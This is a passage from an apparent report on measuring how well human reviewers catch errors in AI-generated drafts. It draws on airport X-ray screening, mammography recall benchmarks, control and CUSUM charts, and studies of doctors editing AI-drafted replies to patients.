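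The planted threats also change the conditions of the test, because a screener who sees several artificial guns a week expects guns and might catch fewer real ones if the airport switched the software off. An airport that runs the software continuously avoids this problem, at least for weapons that resemble the planted ones. The system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how well it works. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, but those airports may have differed in other ways.

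Covert tests cover more of the checkpoint, because a tester tries to carry a prohibited item past security and the staff have to find and stop it. In an internal Homeland Security test in 2015, the US Transportation Security Administration failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. The article suggests that the failures may have happened partly because people have difficulty finding a second or third object after the first.

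That figure measures failures of the whole checkpoint, not just objects missed on X-ray images. A checkpoint can fail a covert test because the scanner did not show the object clearly, or because an officer stopped the right bag and then searched it badly. So a screener could score well on projected images at a checkpoint that fails most covert tests. Threat Image Projection tests one person at one step many times, while covert tests check the whole process but are few. An organisation that plants errors in a review queue should likewise check from time to time that flagged drafts stay unpublished.

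### When people widen the category instead

Levari and colleagues found the opposite effect, called prevalence-induced concept change, in a 2018 paper in *Science*. They asked people to pick out the blue dots from a range of purple to blue. As blue dots became rarer, participants began to count as blue some dots that they had earlier called purple. They widened the category in the same way when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer. At a review gate, the same effect would lead a reviewer who runs out of serious errors to start flagging minor ones, such as awkward commas.

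Later work by Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and colleagues found that feedback can determine which way people shift. According to a summary by Caruso and colleagues, rarity made people stricter about what belonged in the category when they learned after each answer whether they were right, but made them widen the category when they received no feedback. People who get feedback are repeatedly told that "absent" was correct, while those who get none may start to wonder whether they have been saying "absent" too often.

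The widening is less reliable outside simple sorting tasks. In Wolfe's study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, feedback produced the usual low-prevalence effect. Without feedback, there was only a slight widening, which could have been due to chance. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu and colleagues asked novices and experts to tell cancerous blood cells from normal ones. Caruso and colleagues report that both groups became stricter with feedback and did not shift significantly without it.

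Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers, however, missed targets more often when they were rare, even without receiving any feedback. This was probably because they already knew the targets were rare, since a message before each set of images described the frequency as high, medium or low. The blood-cell study's claim about feedback is also limited to people who have no prior knowledge of how common the targets are. People who review AI-generated content before release often have some idea of how common errors are. If a manager announces that the new AI system is 99.8% accurate, reviewers may need stronger evidence before they flag something, even if no one tells them whether a particular decision was right.

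The effect of rarity probably also depends on the kind of fault. A reference either exists or it doesn't, so reviewers are unlikely to change what they count as an invented one when such references become rare. Whether a sentence is misleading or a tone is too familiar is a matter of degree, much like the colour of a dot, so reviewers could begin to count milder cases as faults when clear ones become rare. This is an inference from laboratory tasks, none of which involved people reviewing AI-written text.

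### How far a flag rate should fall

Suppose an AI system improves and the defect rate drops from 2% to 0.2%. Reviewer A, from the example at the start of the report, flagged 258 of 10,000 drafts at the old rate. The table shows what could happen at the new rate if A's sensitivity stays the same and only the threshold changes.

| | Same threshold | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
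| Catch rate | 80% | 61% | 88% |
| False-flag rate | 1% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Caught errors, of 20 | 16 | 12 | 18 |
| False flags | 100 | 20 | 240 |
| **Total flags** | **116** | **32** | **257** |
| Escaped errors | 4 | 8 | 2 |

With the looser threshold, A still flags 2.6% of drafts, so a manager would see no sign that nine-tenths of the errors have gone. With the stricter threshold, the flag rate falls to 0.3%, which looks like very good news about the AI system, but twice as many errors escape as would at the old threshold. Re-reading the flagged drafts would make the stricter reviewer look best, because 38% of those drafts contain real errors, compared with 14% at the old threshold and 7% at the looser one.

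It is reasonable to raise the threshold for flagging somewhat when errors are rarer, because the same odd-looking draft is less likely to be defective. If an escaped error is 19 times as bad as a false flag, as before, A's best threshold at the new defect rate catches about 71% of errors and produces about 59 flags, so 32 flags are too few and 257 are far too many.

### Rules for planting errors

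Planted errors can separate these cases, but their usefulness depends on how the organisation plants them.

Planted errors should be realistic. The best ones are errors that the same AI system has made before, including some that reviewers missed, placed in drafts that otherwise look normal. An organisation that plants only obvious errors, as Anthropic did in its study of 1,053 testers, will learn whether its reviewers are paying attention, but not whether they can catch the errors that usually get through.

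The planted errors should also be varied, and the organisation should calculate the catch rate separately for each serious kind of error. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers will get better at finding whatever kind is planted most often. If all the planted errors are wrong dates, the catch rate for wrong dates will rise, and the organisation won't know how often reviewers catch other kinds of error.

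Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors, since they may resent finding out by accident, but they should not know when or where. If planted errors always arrive on Monday morning, they only measure attention at that time. Once the reviewer has decided on a draft, it makes sense to reveal any planted error, especially one the reviewer missed. Becker and colleagues recommend this because a target that people never notice can't change their sense of how common targets are. Feedback on every draft could make errors seem rarer, since nearly all of it would confirm that nothing was wrong.

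The number of planted errors needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If a reviewer's true catch rate is 80%, 20 planted errors give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. With 100 the margin is about 8 points, and with 400 about 4. But adding 100 planted errors to 10,000 drafts that contain 20 real ones would make errors six times as common, and reviewers would probably become more alert. An organisation that wants to measure how reviewers perform under ordinary conditions should spread the planted errors over many months, as Evans and colleagues did. If it also wants the extra alertness, it should keep planting errors at a steady rate.

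Finally, every planted error has to be removed before release, including those that reviewers pass. The safest method is to plant the error in a copy of a draft, give the copy a hidden label and have the release software block anything with that label. The original draft goes through review separately. The ordinary flag rate also has to exclude flags on planted errors. At the old threshold, reviewer A would catch about 80 of 100 planted errors, and adding those to the 116 ordinary flags would make the AI system look much worse than it is.

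## Breast screening: setting a normal range for flags and watching for drift

Radiologists who read screening mammograms also work through long runs of mostly normal images. The reader either clears a woman until her next routine screen or recalls her for more tests, such as extra images or a biopsy. Screening programmes have counted these decisions for decades, and many also track the women readers cleared, so they can estimate how many cancers readers missed. Most organisations with a review gate have no such count of the errors their reviewers missed.

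Each of the main screening measures has a counterpart at a review gate.

| Screening measure | Definition | Counterpart at a review gate |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Share of screened women whom readers recall | Flag rate |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found through recall, per 1,000 women screened | Caught errors per 1,000 items (defect rate × catch rate) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of recalled women who have cancer | Share of flags that are correct |
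| Interval cancer rate | Cancers that appear after a clear result and before the next screen | Escaped errors that someone later discovers |

*National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) includes data from 458,175 screens at US clinics using tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in layers. Of every 1,000 women screened, readers recalled 83. About six of the 83 had cancer, so the positive predictive value was roughly 7%. Of the 917 whom readers cleared, an average of slightly less than one received a cancer diagnosis within a year.

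These figures fit the flag-rate formula from the start of the report. About 0.66% of the screens involved cancer, readers caught 87.4% of those cancers, and they recalled 7.8% of the women without cancer. The formula gives 0.0066 × 0.874 + 0.9934 × 0.078 = 0.083, which matches the recall rate of 8.3%. More than nine-tenths of the recalls were false alarms.

### Acceptable ranges in the US and Europe

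The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® Atlas*, the 2013 edition of the US manual for breast imaging, gives clinics both benchmarks that show how US readers perform and acceptable ranges chosen by a panel of experts. The panel's acceptable range for the recall rate is 5% to 12%. The benchmarks and the acceptable ranges can differ, since most readers in a country could be recalling too many women. The College has since updated both with newer data and merged them into one table in the *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (November 2025), so a clinic should take its current limits from there.

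Under the European Commission's *European Quality Assurance Scheme for Breast Cancer Services* (2025), a voluntary certification scheme, each programme should establish its own baseline for recall, cancer detection and interval cancers, then monitor trends, with separate figures for first and later screens. The scheme sets no targets for these three measures. Radiologists must receive their own figures at least once a year. The only numerical limit among the screening results covered here is that fewer than 1% of women cleared after further tests should have to come back ahead of the normal schedule.

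Sever, Pietrosanu and colleagues (2014), in *PB.16. Breast screening mammograms*, cite UK recall targets of under 7% for first screens and under 5% for later ones. The Netherlands adopted a target of 2%. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening*, a systematic review, found that all 11 breast screening guidelines it examined used recall rate as a quality measure. But only five of the 20 quality measures in those guidelines were supported by more than expert opinion in any guideline.

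Onega and colleagues also found that 97.6% of US radiologists using tomosynthesis fell within the acceptable range for cancer detection, but only 75.0% did for recall. The study included 525 radiologists, but these percentages cover only the 84 who had read at least 1,000 tomosynthesis screens. They therefore exclude readers with small caseloads, whose performance is hardest to judge.

An earlier study, *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* (2017), covered 359 radiologists and nearly 1.7 million screens. According to Health Imaging, 92.1% of the radiologists reached the recommended cancer detection rate, but only 59% had an acceptable recall rate. Most of the others recalled too many women, so some radiologists evidently found enough cancers but also raised too many false alarms.

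### Why the range needs a floor

An upper limit on recall rates protects women from needless tests and worry, but if it is the only limit, a reader who recalled nobody would meet the target.

RSNA's *Fewer Recalls Associated with Higher Rates of Interval Breast Cancers* reports that Burnside and colleagues found lower recall went with more interval cancers in the UK's national screening programme. According to AuntMinnie's *Less isn't always more with breast screening recall rate*, one fewer interval cancer went with about 80 extra recalls at later screens and about 180 at first screens. Whether finding one cancer earlier justifies 80 extra recalls depends on how harmful an unnecessary recall is compared with a delayed diagnosis. The study was observational, so the recalls may not account for the whole difference in interval cancers.

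The researchers suggested a minimum recall rate as a benchmark partly because recall figures are available immediately, whereas interval cancers are few and take years to appear. A review gate has the same problem. An organisation can count its flags at the end of each week, but customers may not find the errors that reviewers missed until the following year.

A floor that suits one programme may be wrong for another. Dutch readers recalled 2.14% of women in 2011, well below the US floor of 5%, and found 6.3 cancers per 1,000. US readers using tomosynthesis recalled about four times that percentage and found 5.8 per 1,000. The comparison shows that careful readers can have a recall rate of 2%, but not that Dutch readers are better, because the populations and screening schedules differ and two Dutch readers examine each mammogram. An organisation should therefore set the floor for its own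 review gate from a period when it checked that reviewers were catching errors, rather than borrow one from a company with different drafts.

### Why the recall rate cannot rank readers

The Dutch programme chose its 2% recall target after a laboratory study predicted that readers would find 4.52 cancers per 1,000 women at that rate. *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening* reports that actual detection was 40% higher than predicted, even though recall was close to the target. The difference may have arisen because readers in the laboratory knew their decisions would not affect patients.

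Recall rates can also fall without readers becoming less careful. In the US data, readers recalled 10.3% of women with ordinary digital mammography and 8.3% with tomosynthesis, but they caught almost the same share of cancers with both. The two groups of women differed somewhat, so the type of imaging may not explain the whole gap. Still, a manager who saw only the lower recall rate might have thought the readers had become careless, when they were raising fewer false alarms.

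Miglioretti's group published criteria for acceptable mammogram reading in 2010. She told AuntMinnie in *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured* that critics had objected to using each benchmark separately, so her group combined them. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare similarly advises, in *Performance indicator 3*, that a higher recall rate may be acceptable if it leads to more cancers being found. The equivalent for a review gate is to report each reviewer's flag rate next to the share of their flags that proved correct and the share of planted errors they caught.

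It also helps to record how suspicious the reader was. In the Dutch study *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, 21 radiologists scored mammograms from −100 (no suspicion) to 100 (highest suspicion) during normal work. With these scores and five years of follow-up, the researchers could calculate what would have happened if each reader had used a stricter or looser threshold. At the actual recall rate of 2.33%, a stricter threshold would have missed substantially more cancers, while a looser one would have found relatively few more. The researchers couldn't have calculated this from yes-or-no decisions alone. Reviewers of AI-generated content could enter a similar score in their approval software for a sample of drafts, with little extra effort.

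### Following up the women whom readers cleared

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could reduce radiologists' reading work without increasing the number of missed cancers. Two radiologists normally read each Swedish screening mammogram. In the trial's AI group, the software's assessment of each mammogram determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the software also helped them detect cancers.

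*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which readers recalled 2.2% of women with AI support and 2.0% without it. They found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The higher detection rate was encouraging, but some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have caused no trouble before the next screen. Recall rates could not show which cancers the readers had missed. To find out, the researchers had to wait for cancers to appear among the women the readers had cleared.

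*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. That is about 82 cancers among 53,043 women and 93 among 52,872, using the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

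Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI-supported reading if its interval cancer rate was less than 20% above the normal rate. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading passed because the top of that interval was just under the 20% limit, but the trial did not show that it reduced the interval cancer rate. Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. But sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it also rises when readers find slow-growing cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected.

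Follow-up of this kind is slow and needs a very large number of women. The last women joined in December 2022, and the results came out in January 2026. Of the more than 100,000 women who took part, about 175 had interval cancers.

Many interval cancers are not reading errors. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers in a Swiss programme. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing in the other 82. The European scheme therefore separately tracks the share of interval cancers that were already visible and detectable on the earlier mammogram. An organisation that investigates an escaped error should also ask whether the reviewer could have seen it in the material on the screen. Whoever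 judges this should examine the item among others that turned out fine, because a fault is easier to see when you know it is there.

Cancer registries record nearly all the diagnoses in their area, but there is no equivalent record of mistakes in product descriptions. Complaints and corrections are worth logging, though they cover only the errors that someone noticed and reported. A blind second review of passed items finds missed errors faster and less selectively. Reviewers A and B, from the example at the start of the report, had nearly the same flag rate, but A let through 40 errors in 10,000 drafts and B let through 160. A random sample of 1,000 passed drafts from each would contain about 4 errors from A and 16 from B. A second reviewer who catches 80% of them would find about 3 and 13, which is usually enough to tell A and B apart.

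### Comparing reviewers with different caseloads

A reviewer who has seen few items can have an unusual flag rate by chance. In breast screening, this problem is most severe for cancer detection rates, because a reader may find only four or five cancers in 1,000 mammograms. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* proposes a minimum of 2.4 cancers per 1,000, the rate that 90% of US readers exceed. A reader passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval around their rate is above that minimum.

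A typical reader, who finds 4.4 cancers per 1,000, would need to read roughly 4,000 mammograms before the whole interval was above the minimum rate. The European scheme expects radiologists to read between 3,500 and 11,000 a year, so a reader near the bottom of that range would need about a year to pass the test.

For flag rates, a manager can start with the team's baseline and calculate how far a reviewer might stray from it by chance. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side:

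**limits = baseline ± 3 × √(baseline × (1 − baseline) ÷ number of items)**

With a baseline of 4%, the limits narrow as the number of items grows.

| Items reviewed | Expected flags | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | none | 9.9% |
| 500 | 20 | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| 2,000 | 80 | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 3.4% | 4.6% |

A reviewer who flags 2 of 100 items gives the manager no reason for concern, but one who flags 40 of 2,000 is below the lower limit, even though both have a flag rate of 2%. The limits narrow as the number of items grows, forming a funnel on a graph, so statisticians call the graph a funnel plot.

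The calculation assumes that all reviewers receive similar items. If one person reviews legal notices and another reviews birthday greetings, their flag rates should differ, and both rates may fall outside the limits even if both people are doing good work. The simplest remedy is to assign items at random. Where that isn't possible, the manager should compare reviewers only on the same type of item.

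### A weekly control chart

The same limits can show whether a reviewer or a whole team has changed over time. A control chart plots the weekly flag rate, with lines for the baseline and each limit.

Suppose a team reviews 500 items a week and has a baseline flag rate of 4%. It should flag about 20 items a week, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 4.4 flags. Three standard deviations are about 13 flags, so the limits are roughly 7 and 33 flags, or 1.4% and 6.6%. A week with 14 flags is within these limits, but a week with five (1%) suggests the flag rate has changed, because chance alone would produce five or fewer less than once in 10,000 weeks.

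A signal means that something has probably changed, possibly for the better, but the chart doesn't show what. A steady chart doesn't prove that the gate works, because a reviewer who has always missed most errors can also have a steady flag rate. The baseline should therefore come from weeks in which planted errors or blind second reviews showed a good catch rate. The flag rate can also stay steady while the drafts improve, because reviewers may start to flag milder faults as serious ones become rare, as the experiments with coloured dots suggest.

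Weekly limits detect sudden collapses well but moderate declines slowly. If the team's true flag rate halves to 2%, the team will flag about ten items a week, which is still inside the limits. Only about one week in eight would fall below the lower limit, so the chart would take around eight weeks on average to signal the decline.

### When a week with no flags is normal

With a lower baseline, the weekly chart can't detect a fall in the flag rate. If the baseline is 0.5%, a team that reviews 500 items expects 2.5 flags a week. The probability of no flags is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%, so a team whose performance hasn't changed will have about four such weeks a year. The chart's lower limit is below zero, so even a week with no flags wouldn't cross it.

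The remedy is to add up the evidence over several weeks. Three weeks in a row without a flag would happen by chance only about once in 1,800 three-week periods. But waiting for runs of zeros wastes information, because a single flag would restart the count even if the team had flagged almost nothing for months.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead keeps a running total of the shortfall in flags. In a workable version for this team, the total starts at zero. Each week the manager adds 2 and subtracts the number of flags, resetting the total to zero if it is negative. The manager investigates when the total reaches 8. Because 2 lies between the 2.5 flags a week expected at the baseline and the 1.25 expected if the flag rate halves, the total tends to fall back towards zero at the baseline and to climb after a large drop in the flag rate.

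| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

These weeks contain 9 flags where the manager would expect 20, though no single week would look strange alone. The total reaches 8 in the last week.

A lower threshold detects changes sooner but produces more false alarms. With a threshold of 8, a team that hasn't changed would trigger an alarm about once every 290 weeks on average. If the flag rate halved, an alarm would come after ten or eleven weeks on average, and if the team stopped flagging altogether, it would come within four. With a threshold of 5, there would be a false alarm about once every 61 weeks. These figures assume that the weekly volume stays at 500. If it varies, the amount added each week should change in proportion. A second total, which rises when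 there are too many flags, can be used to detect increases.

### Finding the cause of a change

When a chart gives a signal, the manager has to find out why. The drafts may be better, the mix of items may have changed, or reviewers may be applying a different standard, tired, or paying less attention. It makes sense to start with the checks that need only existing records.

A changed mix is the easiest explanation to confirm. In the UK service that Sever and colleagues studied, readers recalled 9.1% of women at first screens, where there was no earlier mammogram for comparison, and 3.6% at later ones. First screens made up about a fifth of the total, and the overall recall rate was 4.8%. If the share of first screens had doubled, the overall rate would have risen to about 5.9% without any change in how readers treated either group. To test for this at a review gate, the manager calculates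 the flag rate for each type of item, then uses those rates to recalculate the overall rate with the old mix. If the drop disappears, the changed mix explains it.

If the drop remains, the next step is to mix some old items into reviewers' normal work without telling them which they are. The set should include both sound items and items that someone else has confirmed are defective. The old items haven't changed, so if reviewers now flag clearly fewer of them, better drafts can't be the whole explanation. The set shouldn't consist only of items the same reviewer flagged before. Some of those flags were lucky catches, so the reviewer would probably flag fewer of those items the second time even if nothing had changed.

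A new standard and a tired reviewer can both reduce flags on old items, but usually for different faults. If the team has decided to stop flagging informal wording, flags for wording will fall while reviewers still catch invented figures. The change will often begin on a particular date and affect several people. A tired reviewer is likely to miss serious errors too, including planted ones, and may miss more of them late in a session. To tell the causes apart, the manager can compare the first and last hour of each session, check the time spent on each item, and ask reviewers whether anyone has told them to apply a rule differently.

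The last check is a blind second review of items that reviewers passed before and after the drop. The second reviewer should see the two groups mixed, without dates, and apply one written standard to both. If serious errors are more common in the later group, reviewers are letting more of them through. If they are less common, and reviewers still catch planted errors at the old rate, the drafts have probably improved.

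| Cause | Flag rate within each item type | Old items reviewed again | Planted serious errors | Errors among passed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better drafts | Falls | Same verdicts | Caught as before | Fewer |
| Changed mix | Stays the same | Same verdicts | Caught as before | Same within each type |
| Changed standard | Falls for some kinds of fault | Fewer flags for those faults | Caught as before, if the standard still covers them | More of the faults no longer flagged |
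| Tired reviewer | Falls, often late in sessions | Fewer flags, including serious faults | Missed more often | More, including serious ones |

Several causes can operate at once. An AI system may improve in the same month that its reviewers, seeing fewer errors, start to read less carefully. The items they pass could then contain about as many errors as before, and the warning would be that reviewers miss more of the planted errors.

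The manager should reset the baseline only after these checks. Suppose the flag rate fell because reviewers were inattentive, and the team accepts the lower rate as normal just because it has lasted two months. The chart's baseline will then reflect inattentive review, and the chart may give a signal only when someone starts reading properly again.

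## AI-drafted replies to patients: which errors doctors sent on

Unlike a radiologist reading a mammogram, who can only clear the woman or recall her, a doctor reviewing an AI-drafted reply to a patient can rewrite it and send it immediately. A draft that the doctor has flagged may therefore still reach the patient with its error uncorrected.

Patients in many US health systems write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical records. More than 100 systems now use AI to draft the replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot at Stanford. A language model received the patient's message, the note from the last clinic visit, and selected facts from the record, such as age and allergies. The clinician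 saw the resulting draft with the message and clicked either "start with draft", which let them edit the draft or send it unchanged, or "start blank reply", which discarded it.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft to edit and "send". Four drafts contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's illness as a stomach bug when the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

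Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only five noticed the ketoacidosis, Medical Economics reports. On average, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one error.

To catch the ketoacidosis error, a doctor has to work out from the patient's message what the reply should contain, which is most of the work the draft was meant to save. Checking whether each sentence of the draft is true isn't enough, because general advice about stomach viruses may be accurate even though this child needed urgent care. But difficult diagnosis can't fully explain why doctors missed errors, because most also missed the misspelled medicine.

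### Edited and still wrong

Seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors per draft must have edited the text but left the error in.

Across the four drafts, doctors edited between 55% and 65% of the faulty copies but corrected the error in only about a third. A clinic that counted every edit as a caught error would have estimated the catch rate at nearly twice its true value, even if it had known which drafts were faulty.

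### What the doctors thought of the tool

After the task, 95% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Only one doctor had corrected every error, so at least 17 of the 18 who called the drafts trustworthy had sent at least one reply containing an error.

Their opinion was understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts contained none of these errors, and doctors had no reason to think less of the tool for mistakes they didn't notice. High satisfaction therefore doesn't show that review is working, since the doctors who miss the most errors see the fewest problems with the tool.

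The survey came after the task, so it can't show that trust caused the misses. Another survey, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), asked about AI-drafted clinical documents. People who trusted the tools more reported checking less of the output, and those who had seen errors reported checking more. On average, respondents said they checked 70% of the output. Some may have skimmed only the passages that rarely contain errors, and the survey could not distinguish this from carelessness.

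### How far the simulation applies

The sample was small. If five of 20 doctors catch an error, the true catch rate for that error could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%. The simulation also included only four errors, and a different four might have been much easier or harder to spot.

No real patient could be harmed, which may have made the doctors less careful than usual. Errors were also probably much more common than in ordinary work. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, by Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), two doctors assessed drafts by GPT-3.5, an old model, at Ohio State University. At least one of them judged the information wrong in 11 of 139 replies to general messages, or 8%. If doctors respond to rare errors as airport screeners do, they would catch an even smaller share in a real inbox. These two differences have opposite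 effects on the share of errors caught, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Newer models probably misspell fewer drug names, but they may still overlook a symptom. Nobody appears to have repeated the simulation with these models, though it would be well worth doing because better drafts give doctors less practice at finding mistakes.

Doctors also make mistakes when they write alone, so a catch rate of one-third doesn't show that patients would be safer without the drafts. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by revising a draft from GPT-4o. Other doctors then rated the answers without knowing how they were written. They rated answers written from scratch as harmful 14 times, and drafts that doctors had reviewed and could edit directly seven times. The answers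 written from scratch were also very short, about 90 characters on average, and the raters found them less complete.

### Live clinics, where doctors flag almost everything

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians in one live pilot used only 2.6% of AI drafts with little or no editing. If every discarded or more heavily edited draft counts as a flag, the flag rate was about 97%. Claude Code users approved more than 90% of the prompts they saw, but neither figure measures the share of errors that reviewers caught.

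A more recent paper, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. Three of the seven live pilots it covered reported a use rate, the share of available drafts that clinicians chose to start from. The rates were 12%, 17.5% and 20%. A draft counts as used once a clinician clicks "start with draft", even if they then delete every word.

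The use rate also depends on how researchers calculate it. Garcia and colleagues at Stanford got the 20% figure by calculating a rate for each clinician and averaging those rates. Across all messages, clinicians used about 1,400 of 9,621 drafts, or 14%. This figure is lower because clinicians who answered more messages tended to use a smaller share of their drafts.

How often drafts are used also depends on who is replying. Among Stanford's primary care staff, pharmacists used 44% of drafts, while doctors and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, used 15%. In the pilot with the 17.5% rate, use later rose to 35.8%, but by then 17 nurses had joined the 27 doctors, so the drafts may not have improved. After staff rewrote the model's instructions earlier in the same pilot, clinicians gave fewer drafts a thumbs-down but used them no more often.

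### Why doctors discard sound drafts

One Stanford clinician described a draft reply to a patient who needed a refill. It was almost a whole letter, but the clinician would have written one sentence promising to send the prescription. A clinician who discards that draft is objecting to its length, and the information in it may still be correct. Of 57 negative comments in the Stanford survey, 14 were about voice or tone, eight were about length, and only five were about accuracy.

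At Ohio State, the doctors who completed a pilot of the tool voted unanimously against adopting it. They said that reviewing and editing the drafts added to their mental workload, and that existing software could do much the same job. Lee and colleagues say that how often doctors use the drafts is a poor indicator of the tool's effect on doctors' workload or patient care.

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, ran an automated error checker on 1,570 drafts from Stanford, of which clinicians had used 132. The checker flagged 307 drafts, so at least 1,131 of the 1,438 discarded drafts had no flagged error. Some of those probably had errors that the checker missed, since in a set of 100 drafts a doctor found errors in 57 and the checker in 36. The checker also counts faults such as a lack of empathy as errors,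 so a flagged draft was not necessarily dangerous.

Clinicians tended to use drafts with fewer flagged errors. The checker found an average of 0.69 errors in each draft they discarded and 0.27 in each draft they used as a starting point. Before editing, the 132 drafts they used still contained about 36 flagged errors in total.

### What doctors change when they edit

Among the eye doctors' changes, Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions of unnecessary detail, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content and 9 rewordings. Only 19% of the changes were corrections. Some of the additions may also have mattered for safety, since two of the worst drafts in Biro's simulation were dangerous because of what they left out. The proportions will differ elsewhere. In examples from another pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors kept the model's pleasantries and changed the substance.

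Some of the corrections were important. The model said surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, and one doctor changed this to say they do. But the doctors also let through statements they disagreed with. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. The reviewing doctor would have said two weeks but left it because it was "not completely wrong", so an edit log would record this as agreement.

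When the eye doctors edited a draft directly, they spent about 50 seconds on it, roughly as long as they took to write an answer from scratch. The time they saved came from the three-quarters of drafts they didn't edit, which gives a busy doctor a reason to let small disagreements pass. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, warns that editing may take even longer than writing.

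The Dartmouth team also adapted a model to its doctors' replies, which reduced editing by 26%, according to Patient Care Online (2026). That would save doctors work, but it doesn't mean they would catch more errors. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," one of the researchers said. A draft in the doctor's own style gives the doctor fewer reasons to edit, and it could also make a missing diagnosis harder to notice.

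### What a clinic would have to log

An edit log records only whether the text changed. To find out whether the clinician caught an error, someone has to look for it in both the draft and the sent reply.

| What the doctor did | Edit log | Error in draft? | Error in reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added an urgent warning that the draft lacked | Edited | Yes | No |
| Shortened the draft but left out the same warning | Edited | Yes | Yes |
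| Shortened a sound draft | Edited | No | No |
| Discarded a dangerous draft and wrote a safe reply | Discarded | Yes | No |
| Discarded a sound draft for its tone | Discarded | No | No |
| Sent a faulty draft unchanged | Unedited | Yes | Yes |

The clinic needs to keep the patient's message, the original draft and the final reply together, even when the doctor started from a blank page. This is practical, as Chen and colleagues obtained 146,681 such sets from three months of Stanford messages. The doctor probably stopped an error if the discarded draft advised rest and the final reply told the patient to go to hospital, but probably just preferred different wording if both gave the same advice.

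Recording why the clinician made each change would also help. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), on AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays, describes the intent behind each edit, such as replacing a vague diagnosis with a specific one, and separates edits that most clinicians would make from those that reflect personal taste. A clinic could offer a few one-click reasons, including "quicker to write it myself". The software should record whether the clinician had the draft open long enough to read it, because ignoring a draft is different from rejecting it.

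Even this record can't include errors the clinician never noticed. To find those, the clinic needs a blind second review of a random sample of drafts and final replies. An automated checker can suggest where to look but can't replace the second reviewer. The better version of Chen and colleagues' checker found 58% of the specific errors a doctor had identified, and more than half of its labels were wrong.

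Planting errors in drafts would measure the catch rate directly, but doing so in a live inbox is risky. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes a test inbox, separate from real medical records, where a clinic could plant errors safely. The results would have a weakness that Biro's simulation also had, because the doctors would know that no patient was waiting for the reply.

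### Editing by instruction

Sharma and colleagues also tested an interface in which doctors typed instructions such as "remove the first sentence" and the model rewrote the draft with its changes highlighted. Doctors changed 35% of drafts this way, compared with 24% when they edited directly. They rated this method less demanding, and the raters judged the resulting answers slightly less harmful. But a draft that needed changes took 85 seconds instead of 50, and the rewriting sometimes introduced new errors.

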